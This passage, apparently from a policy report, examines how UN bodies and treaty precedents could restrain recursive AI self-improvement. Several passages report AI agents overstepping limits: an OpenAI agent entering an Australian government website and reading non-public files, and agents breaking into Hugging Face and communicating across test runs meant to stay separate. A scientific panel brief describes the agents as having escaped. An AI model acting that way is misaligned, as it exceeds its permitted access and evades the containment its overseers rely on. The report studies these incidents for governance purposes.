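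The final text kept restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, so a commander still couldn't legally use a wholly unpredictable weapon. But these cuts removed much of the wording that engineers could have used to test for compliance. A rule on self-improvement would need similar wording. Traceability, for example, would require a log of which changes AI agents made to a model's training code.

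### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year. The United States suggested taking five years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relies on reporting by The Guardian.

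Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed words, around all the main parts of the proposal. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for countries to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

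The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got the non-committal process they wanted. Both judgements are reasonable, because the group's task has changed from listing elements for an instrument to writing one, but any party can still stop that instrument from becoming law.

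Russia and the United States both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. But diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately delayed the November talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. China, Ukraine and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one.

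The two years end in November 2028, eight months after OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher. If talks on AI self-improvement moved at this speed, the technology would change several times while they were under way.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Governments have also voted on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions don't need consensus and aren't binding on this subject. In December 2023 they adopted the first by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, asking Guterres to collect countries' views. A second passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions.

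In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States had supported the earlier two but voted against this one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it also changed sides on a separate resolution about military AI, warning that the resolution could lead towards global governance. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call in the same committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. In November, the consensus rule kept the word "negotiate" out of the Geneva decision.

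These countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 2008 when they banned cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on self-improving AI could establish a norm, but it would leave most frontier developers free to continue. Negotiating by consensus, by contrast, would give Russia a veto, even though it has no company at the frontier and an agreement mainly needs the United States and China.

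### The ban on blinding lasers

Parties to the same convention, under the same consensus rule, banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, before armies had made wide use of them. The ICRC presents this as proof that governments can act early. The parties have not banned a whole new category of weapon since. They did revise the rules on mines in 1996 and adopt a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, which Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* overlooks when it reports that they have adopted no new law on weapons for 30 years.

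Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995 the United States was developing portable laser weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That September, a few weeks before the agreement, the US Defense Department announced that it would prohibit the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

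The protocol is narrow. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and defines a serious disability as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes, roughly the usual legal standard for blindness. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. The protocol has no inspectors, and it doesn't ban research.

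| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Self-improving AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Little use so far | Mostly prototypes | True of fully autonomous RSI, but automated research is routine |
| Small cost of giving it up | Armies kept their other lasers | Companies would give up a faster way to build better models |
| Agreed definition | Designed to blind, with a medical threshold | None |
| Visible violations | Doctors can examine eye injuries | Work inside data centres is hard to see |
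| Consent of leading countries | The United States changed its policy in time | The US government opposes global regulation |

Shared fear also helped governments agree to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995. Any army that used them could expect its own soldiers to be blinded once cheap copies spread. An AI system that escaped control could similarly harm the country that built it, but this will affect governments' decisions only if they believe it, and they can't see the harm in advance.

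Fully autonomous RSI is therefore a better candidate for an early ban than automated research in general. Nobody would have to give up something already in use, and OpenAI already accepts limits on it. But the laser protocol worked without inspectors because armies had little to gain from secretly blinding people. A developer could gain much from letting its models improve each other, so a similarly narrow ban on RSI would need verification.

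### A forum for weapons

Even a strong protocol on autonomous weapons would not regulate most AI self-improvement, because the convention covers weapons and their use in armed conflict. A company that uses AI agents to train a new general-purpose model is doing civilian research, and the model isn't a weapon just because someone could later put it in one. The September text would also cover little military research, because negotiators removed its references to design and development.

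If an army later used that company's model to control its drones, a protocol could require the drones to keep to their assigned targets, but the same model could continue building its successor in the company's data centre.

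## What existing UN bodies can do

No part of the United Nations supervises civilian AI research. Several UN bodies could still act on recursive self-improvement (RSI) under their existing powers, though none had limited it by early December 2026. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The bodies that have warned most clearly about losing control of AI can't make binding decisions.

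### The General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly sets the UN's budget, but it can only make recommendations to governments. It needs a two-thirds majority on important questions, such as peace and security, and a simple majority on most others. Abstentions are not counted as votes.

The Assembly can also create new bodies and open treaty negotiations, even when many countries object. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to approve a Russian proposal to negotiate a convention on cybercrime. The United States and EU countries voted against the proposal but took part in the talks. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024.

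In 2024 the Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. In the American resolution, the Assembly asks countries not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. A developer's use of an unreleased model to build its successor could arguably fall under this request, but the resolution doesn't mention self-improvement.

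The latest text is a Russian draft on the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию* (2026) lists Brazil, India and China among its supporters. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

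CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western countries particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology. These accounts all come from Russian media and rely heavily on Russia's deputy envoy, who dismissed the Western objections as tricks. None of them mentions a limit on self-improvement. But the vote suggests that many governments care more about getting access to AI than slowing it down, so they may see such a limit as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead.

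### How the cloning treaty became a declaration

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty that would have banned only the cloning of babies and left embryo research for later talks. The Assembly set up a committee to work on it, but a rival group led by Costa Rica, with American support, insisted on banning both at once.

In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to put off the question of a treaty on human cloning for two years, a delay the Assembly later cut to one. A year later governments gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a declaration instead. In the declaration, adopted in March 2005, the Assembly asked countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of embryo research could read this as a total ban, while Britain could answer that its research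 was compatible with human dignity. The wording won a majority and left each country free to keep its own law.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of yes and no votes in favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on cloning, 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 | 71% | Countries kept their different laws |
| Opening talks on cybercrime, 2019 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 57% | A convention five years later |
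| Appointing the scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% | The panel began work despite American opposition |
| Russian draft on AI, November 2026 (committee) | 79 | 57 | 42 | 58% | Full Assembly due to consider it in December |

The size of the initial majority was a poor predictor of whether talks would produce a treaty. The cybercrime talks began with the narrowest support in the table and produced one, partly because opponents kept negotiating. The cloning talks failed because supporters of a broad ban would not accept a narrow one first.

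The resolution that opens the AI talks should settle whether they cover only fully autonomous RSI, to avoid a similar split. It could also promise separate talks on superintelligence and automated research, but France and Germany's experience shows that this may not satisfy anyone who thinks the narrow ban would make the rest look acceptable.

### The Security Council and resolution 1540

Once the Security Council determines that something threatens international peace, it can order measures that every UN member must carry out. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Council can act on threats other than war. In 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to peace and security.

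The closest precedent for a worldwide rule on AI companies is Security Council resolution 1540 of April 2004. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had recently admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, and existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and barely covered private networks like his. The Council unanimously ordered every country to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries also had to control the materials needed to make them. India, Pakistan and Israel had to obey the resolution even though they had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The vote came about seven months after President Bush proposed the resolution.

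A committee of the Council collects reports on what each country has done and arranges help for those that ask. More than 180 countries have reported at least once. But the committee can't punish anyone, and its 2022 review found that many countries still had gaps in their laws. Some governments also objected that 15 countries had no right to legislate for all the others.

A similar resolution could require every government to forbid companies in its territory from running an autonomous self-improvement loop, and to keep a register of large computing clusters. It could stop companies from moving to countries with weak laws much sooner than a treaty could, since governments would not have to ratify it.

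However, such a rule might miss the main developers if it copied the wording of resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A company with a government licence would then fall outside the rule. The rule would stop a rogue laboratory, but the United States or China could still authorise its own companies to continue.

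The Council could close that gap only by restricting governments as well, which it avoided doing when it adopted resolution 1540 in 2004. The five permanent members could accept that resolution because it did not restrict their own nuclear weapons. The resolution also took much of its content from treaties that already covered the weapons, but no treaty yet defines which kinds of self-improvement are forbidden.

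### The briefing of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would make it a matter for the Council.

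An incident in Australia, which has no say over how OpenAI trains its agents, supported that argument. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, while the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that weren't public.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, made the most far-reaching request when he called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

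OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Council that companies shouldn't build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. That would be a demanding condition for RSI, but he didn't ask the Council to impose it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three proposals: common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.

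Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three kinds of cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for governments to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments;
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that affect global security.

The proposed weapons ban would partly repeat existing law, because resolution 1540 already requires countries to forbid private groups from developing biological weapons by any means. The verification proposal is more relevant to self-improvement. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that Amodei also promised Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each release safe. That promise doesn't cover models that Anthropic keeps inside the company.

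Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models were more restricted. The victim of an attack may therefore need a capable model too, which complicates the idea of leaving safety to a few well-guarded developers.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected both a pause and "new global governance structures" in a statement quoted by dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and better regulation, but he spent much of his speech attacking attempts to keep a technological monopoly. General support for cooperation doesn't commit China to slowing its own developers.

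Russia's position received less attention. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy envoy said that people must keep control of AI but each country should decide how. Two permanent members with vetoes therefore wanted to leave the rules to national governments. Britain and France favoured stronger safeguards, and the French foreign minister wanted countries to write common rules within the UN.

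The meeting was a briefing, so nobody voted. President Trump met President Xi the next day, and their governments made a limited agreement, outside the UN, on AI incidents. By early December the Council hadn't adopted any limit on AI development. It could still ask the scientific panel for regular briefings, which might prepare it to act after a serious accident. But for the Council to adopt a binding rule on RSI, the United States and probably Russia would have to change their policies.

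### The human rights bodies

The Human Rights Council has 47 member countries, which the General Assembly elects. It can pass non-binding resolutions by majority and appoint independent experts to investigate a problem. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, runs a separate UN office that monitors and advises countries. He can't order a government or company to do anything.

Türk has used that freedom to speak more bluntly than most UN officials. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, as reported in The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. He called for international red lines and for independent verification to replace companies' own reports, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

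A week later he wrote in an open letter that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News report, says he wanted the countries where frontier companies are based to make human rights due diligence compulsory, verify what the companies' models can do, and require the companies to report serious incidents. He also urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that neither weakens its rules to compete.

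Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute says Türk urged companies to limit RSI immediately. The UN News report on the letter doesn't mention RSI, and the measures it lists would let a company continue after reporting its incidents and completing its assessment. In any case, the letter creates no legal duty.

Human rights due diligence means finding out whom a project might harm, reducing the danger, checking whether that worked and telling the public. In June 2026 Türk's office used it as the basis for a report on countries' duties throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Those duties would apply even before release, a period that many national AI laws barely cover.

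In 2011, the Human Rights Council endorsed principles that call on companies to carry out human rights due diligence. France wrote this into law in 2017, requiring its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious abuses. A country could likewise require a developer to complete an assessment before using a new model to help develop its successor.

The method works best when a company can identify the people at risk, such as workers in a factory. It gives less guidance on a small chance of harming everyone. Two honest companies could assess the same research loop and disagree about whether its risk is acceptable, so a regulator would still need to set a threshold. The method also lacks American support, since the United States stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in 2025.

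### The ITU and UNESCO

The ITU's AI standards are voluntary, but the agency can make binding rules on the use of radio frequencies. Its Radio Regulations are a treaty that divides frequencies among services so that, for example, ships and satellites don't interfere with each other.

In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that the standard's backers are turning it into a public testing system. They could add tests of how well a model does AI research. A poor country without its own AI institute could then check a developer's claims about models it can use, but it couldn't test unreleased models unless the developer cooperated or a government compelled it to.

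UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, can adopt treaties as well as recommendations. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI covers every stage from research to use, and asks governments to ensure they can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. That principle would be harder to apply if a team of AI agents built a successor without human direction. Even if the owner of the computers were known, a decision that caused harm might not have been made by a person.

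UNESCO handled cloning better than the General Assembly did in one respect. In 1997 its members declared that countries should not permit reproductive cloning, without trying to settle the dispute about embryo research. UNESCO could make a similar declaration on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement without defining every kind of automated research. Like the 1997 declaration, it wouldn't be binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026.

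### The Scientific Panel's findings

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and don't represent their governments. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish a report every year, with shorter briefs in between. They aren't allowed to tell governments what to do, and their findings don't need approval from UN officials.

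The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes automated research as a feedback loop in its preliminary July report. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which the Panel thinks would make loss of control more likely. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than people on tasks that took up to two hours but succeeded less often on those that took eight. The Panel considers these results a lower bound because models had improved since the tests.

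The Panel's forecast is vaguer. It places "self-improving agents" in the long term, after large networks of cooperating agents and AI systems that can reason about causes, and gives no dates. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is only 20 months after the report. Such a researcher might still need people to set its goals, but a government that takes "long-term" to mean decades could prepare too late.

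The Panel's report is more useful on human approval. The Panel warns that having a person review every step doesn't necessarily improve the result, and recommends involving people where uncertainty is high, context matters, or automated checks aren't yet possible. That supports limiting compulsory approval to a few important decisions. The Panel also finds that human oversight isn't yet a measurable requirement with clear expectations about when people must intervene and whether they can reverse what an agent has done.

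In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. On its web page for the brief, the Panel adds that OpenAI's agents communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and that nobody had directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. A regulator could test for this, for example by measuring how often agents stop when ordered to and how often they break a restriction. One successful shutdown wouldn't be enough to show that people can stop an agent "reliably". The definition doesn't mention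 self-improvement, so the same tests would work on any agent, including one that trains other models.

Bengio attributes the incident to three conditions that occurred together: the agents had a goal their makers didn't intend, they were able to pursue it, and their environment allowed it. RSI could affect all three, since an agent that trains a successor may pass on its goals, make it more capable and change the safeguards around it. This extends the Panel's argument, because the brief covers agents that escaped, not agents that built new models. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

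The brief appeared two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is quick for the UN. The Panel could publish a brief on RSI just as quickly, giving governments a common account of the evidence before they argued about limits. But the Panel has no right to enter a company or demand data. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and other published research for the September brief. A brief on RSI would face the same redactions that limit what METR can tell the public about Anthropic.

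### The American objection and the case for universal membership

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. Seventy-two countries didn't vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

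According to AP (2026), the United States also refused to give up authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". Secretary-General António Guterres answered that three UN offices had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member.

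The Panel can't give orders, so the complaint about its authority is misplaced, but the suspicion about where it might lead is more reasonable. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the UN advisers who proposed a panel and a dialogue in 2024 wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that nobody can govern technology they don't understand. Guterres says almost the same thing in defence of the Panel, but the two disagree about whether governments should then make rules together.

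Supporters of universal membership argue that AI affects countries that have no part in building it. The Panel's July report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, aren't involved in the major discussions on governing AI. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, Uruguay asked for frameworks that guarantee these countries a fair part. Universal rules would also make it harder for developers to avoid them by moving to a country that had never agreed to them.

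Most countries have little influence over frontier development. According to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models. The two governments could stop most frontier work on their own by agreeing on a limit, but the other 191 UN members couldn't make up for a refusal by either one.

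The remaining tenth still matters, because a tenth of the AI chips that Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, that is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. An agreement between the two leading powers would therefore eventually need other countries to join, and they would have more reason to join if they had helped write it.

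### The Global Dialogue and the one-year deadline

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Participants made more than 150 written submissions, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

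The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* sets out the Dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share experience. The Dialogue can't negotiate a treaty or set a threshold. That makes it easy for governments to attend but gives them little reason to compromise, because nothing depends on the outcome. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the Panel. Governments could use the session to name self-improvement as a subject for later negotiations.

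Guterres wants them to go further. In his September speech to the Assembly, he asked the leading AI countries to share information about risks and work towards a common framework, but gave no date. On 23 November, in Barbados, he asked all member states to develop one "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", Arab News reports. He repeated the call for a framework at a Security Council debate and said AI companies should be accountable in the way makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power are, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*.

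The comparison with aircraft suggests stronger regulation than the request seeks, since governments can ground an unsafe aircraft, while the proposed framework wouldn't be binding. A Secretary-General can call on governments to negotiate and bring a danger to the Security Council's attention, but can't make them agree. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline for almost all of that year.

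An Assembly resolution could assign the request to a named group, with a chair and a date for the first draft. If the group began work in January 2027, it would have about four months before the Dialogue meets and another six before the November 2027 deadline. That might be enough time to agree on common incident reports and a method for measuring automated research. A treaty on RSI by then is very unlikely, since the cybercrime convention took five years.

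| Body | Legal power | Record on self-improving AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommends, creates bodies and opens treaty talks | General AI resolutions; created the Panel and Dialogue | Can't bind governments; divided over access to technology |
| Security Council | Can bind every member state | One briefing on loss of control; no limits | Vetoes, with the United States and Russia favouring national rules |
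| Human Rights Council and High Commissioner | Non-binding resolutions, investigations and appeals | Türk called for red lines and independent verification | No power over companies; the United States doesn't take part in the Council |
| ITU | Binding rules on radio; voluntary AI standards | A benchmark standard that could include research tests | No access to unreleased models |
| UNESCO | Recommendations, and treaties for countries that ratify them | A 2021 recommendation that covers AI research but not RSI specifically | American withdrawal; no enforcement |
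| Scientific Panel on AI | Publishes evidence without recommending policy | Described the feedback loop and defined loss of control | Can't demand data; military AI excluded |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion only | First session in July 2026; no limit on RSI | No power to negotiate |

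## A new international institution, inside or outside the UN

No existing UN body can both inspect an AI company and order it to stop its research. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, issued by a group of leaders in September 2026, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would come closer to having both powers. According to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

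The leaders asked for a meeting of states, not an institution that could halt a developer's work. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their call does not create an agency or specify the thresholds. To restrain recursive self-improvement (RSI), an institution would also need rules for what happens after a developer crosses a threshold.

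### From a developer's report to a decision

Suppose governments have set up an agency with these functions and adopted a threshold like Anthropic's, which is met when the rate of AI progress doubles largely because of automation. A developer then calculates that its models are improving 2.1 times as fast as before.

| Step | Days | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the result to its government | 5 | It attributes the speed-up to new chips, or says that no single model has crossed the line |
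| The government tells the agency | 5 | No national law requires the report, or officials classify it |
| Inspectors examine the developer's logs and experiments | 30 | The developer or its government withholds evidence |
| The agency's technical staff publish a finding | 10 | The margin of error includes the threshold |
| The agency convenes its member states | 10 | A powerful member stays away |
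| The members decide what the developer must do | 30 | One country vetoes the decision, or nobody has agreed on the options beforehand |
| The government orders the developer to comply | 15 | It has no legal power over research, or the developer goes to court |

The sequence takes 105 days even under these optimistic guesses. At double the usual pace, the developer would make about seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

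The first problem could be the developer's own report. In November 2026, Anthropic gave one answer for a single model and another for the company as a whole. An agency would have to decide in advance which answer counts, or developers would choose the one that let them continue.

The developer's government might also withhold the news. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other about them. He was discussing a channel between two governments, but an agency would depend on the same rules.

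The members' decision is probably the hardest step to speed up, because a government that wants its developer to continue gains from every day of argument. Negotiators could remove that advantage if the AI agency's rules required the developer to stop using its new model for AI research on the day it reports, and to wait until the members vote to let it resume. The developer's government would then want the inspectors to finish quickly. International trade rules changed the default in a similar way in 1995. Until then, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

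An automatic stop also gives the developer a reason not to report, so the agency would have to act on information from auditors and whistleblowers too. A powerful country can obstruct even automatic rules. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court in 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges, and some losing countries have since avoided rulings by filing appeals that the court can't hear.

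### The plan that failed in 1946

The UN once considered much more drastic control. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Two months later, a US State Department committee concluded that inspectors couldn't reliably police dangerous atomic plants while rival governments ran them. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run those plants itself, leaving safer research to individual countries. Inspectors would then only have to check whether anyone else was operating such a plant, not judge its purpose.

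The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a version of this plan in June. His version added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

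Under this arrangement, an AI authority would run the only data centres where anyone could train frontier models or use large numbers of AI research agents. It wouldn't have to calculate how much of a private company's research was done by AI, because private frontier research would be illegal.

China might object for the same reason as the Soviet Union, since it would have to accept controls while American companies kept their best models. The two governments could reduce that problem by handing over computers in matching stages. The US government would also have to buy or confiscate data centres from some of the world's richest companies, an obstacle Baruch didn't face because the government owned its atomic plants in 1946.

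### Inspectors, standards and a shared laboratory

Most recent proposals are modelled on organisations that leave the work to individual countries. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Under an agreement with the IAEA, a country declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. If they find a violation, the agency's 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council. No country has a veto on the board, but five have one on the Council, the body that can order sanctions. The board reported North Korea in April 1993. The Council asked it to cooperate but did not order sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test.

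The IAEA's inspectors are also limited by what each country has accepted. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, but joining is voluntary. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, writes in *G7 France* that the protocol has strengthened inspections. He also worries that people in several countries increasingly think nuclear weapons might be good for their security.

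To restrain self-improvement, an AI agency would need more power over the strongest states than the IAEA has. The IAEA inspects the five recognised nuclear powers only at civilian sites they volunteer, and it doesn't limit their weapons. If the United States and China had the same privilege, the agency would inspect almost everyone except the leading developers. Both countries would therefore have to open those developers' research to inspectors and accept a halt that didn't need the Security Council's approval.

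The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) relies on countries' need for each other's airports to get its standards followed. Its 36-member council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. ICAO also audits national regulators, and in 2015 it found serious faults in how Thailand supervised its airlines. Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating.

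A developer that keeps its best model for itself doesn't need customers, but it still needs chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. An AI agency modelled on ICAO would need the governments that control these supplies to allow sales only to developers that followed the agency's rules on internal research. This would give the Netherlands, which signed the leaders' call, more influence than it has as a buyer of AI. But developers could still use the chips they already had, so the restrictions would take months or years to have an effect.

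The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal powers. When one country demands a challenge inspection of another, the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so the accused country and a few allies can't block it. After Russia used its Security Council veto to end a UN investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself.

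An AI agency would need an equally strong right to inspect and a faster way to update its rules. The chemical convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and it also lists chemicals that need closer checks. After the March 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, members took 27 months to add that family of chemicals to the lists. An AI agency could combine a general ban on unsupervised self-improvement with a similar list of forbidden methods, but it would need to be able to revise the list within weeks.

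A joint laboratory would do frontier research instead of policing it. The usual example is CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, which 12 European countries founded in 1954. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that even the United States, China and Russia can share a project. Their partners are the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Such projects can be slow. When the ITER partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016, but its managers now expect research to begin in 2034.

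A joint laboratory modelled on CERN could restrain self-improvement only if its members also banned frontier research everywhere else; otherwise it would be one more competitor. Members would have to decide who could approve using a model to develop its successor. They would also have to keep the model's parameters secret, even though CERN's practice is to publish. A secret project would be harder to hide from foreign scientists working inside the laboratory than from periodic inspectors. But any model the laboratory lost control of might be the most capable in the world.

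All of these organisations took years to create:

| Organisation | First proposal or talks | Founding agreement in force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | November 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 5 months |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
| OPCW | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |

If talks on an AI agency began in January 2027 and moved as fast as the aviation talks, the agency would open in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI expects to have an automated researcher. Governments can start some of the work earlier through a provisional agency, as they did in aviation, where a provisional organisation was operating by June 1945, seven months after the conference began. A provisional AI agency could develop a common measure of research automation and train inspectors while parliaments considered the treaty.

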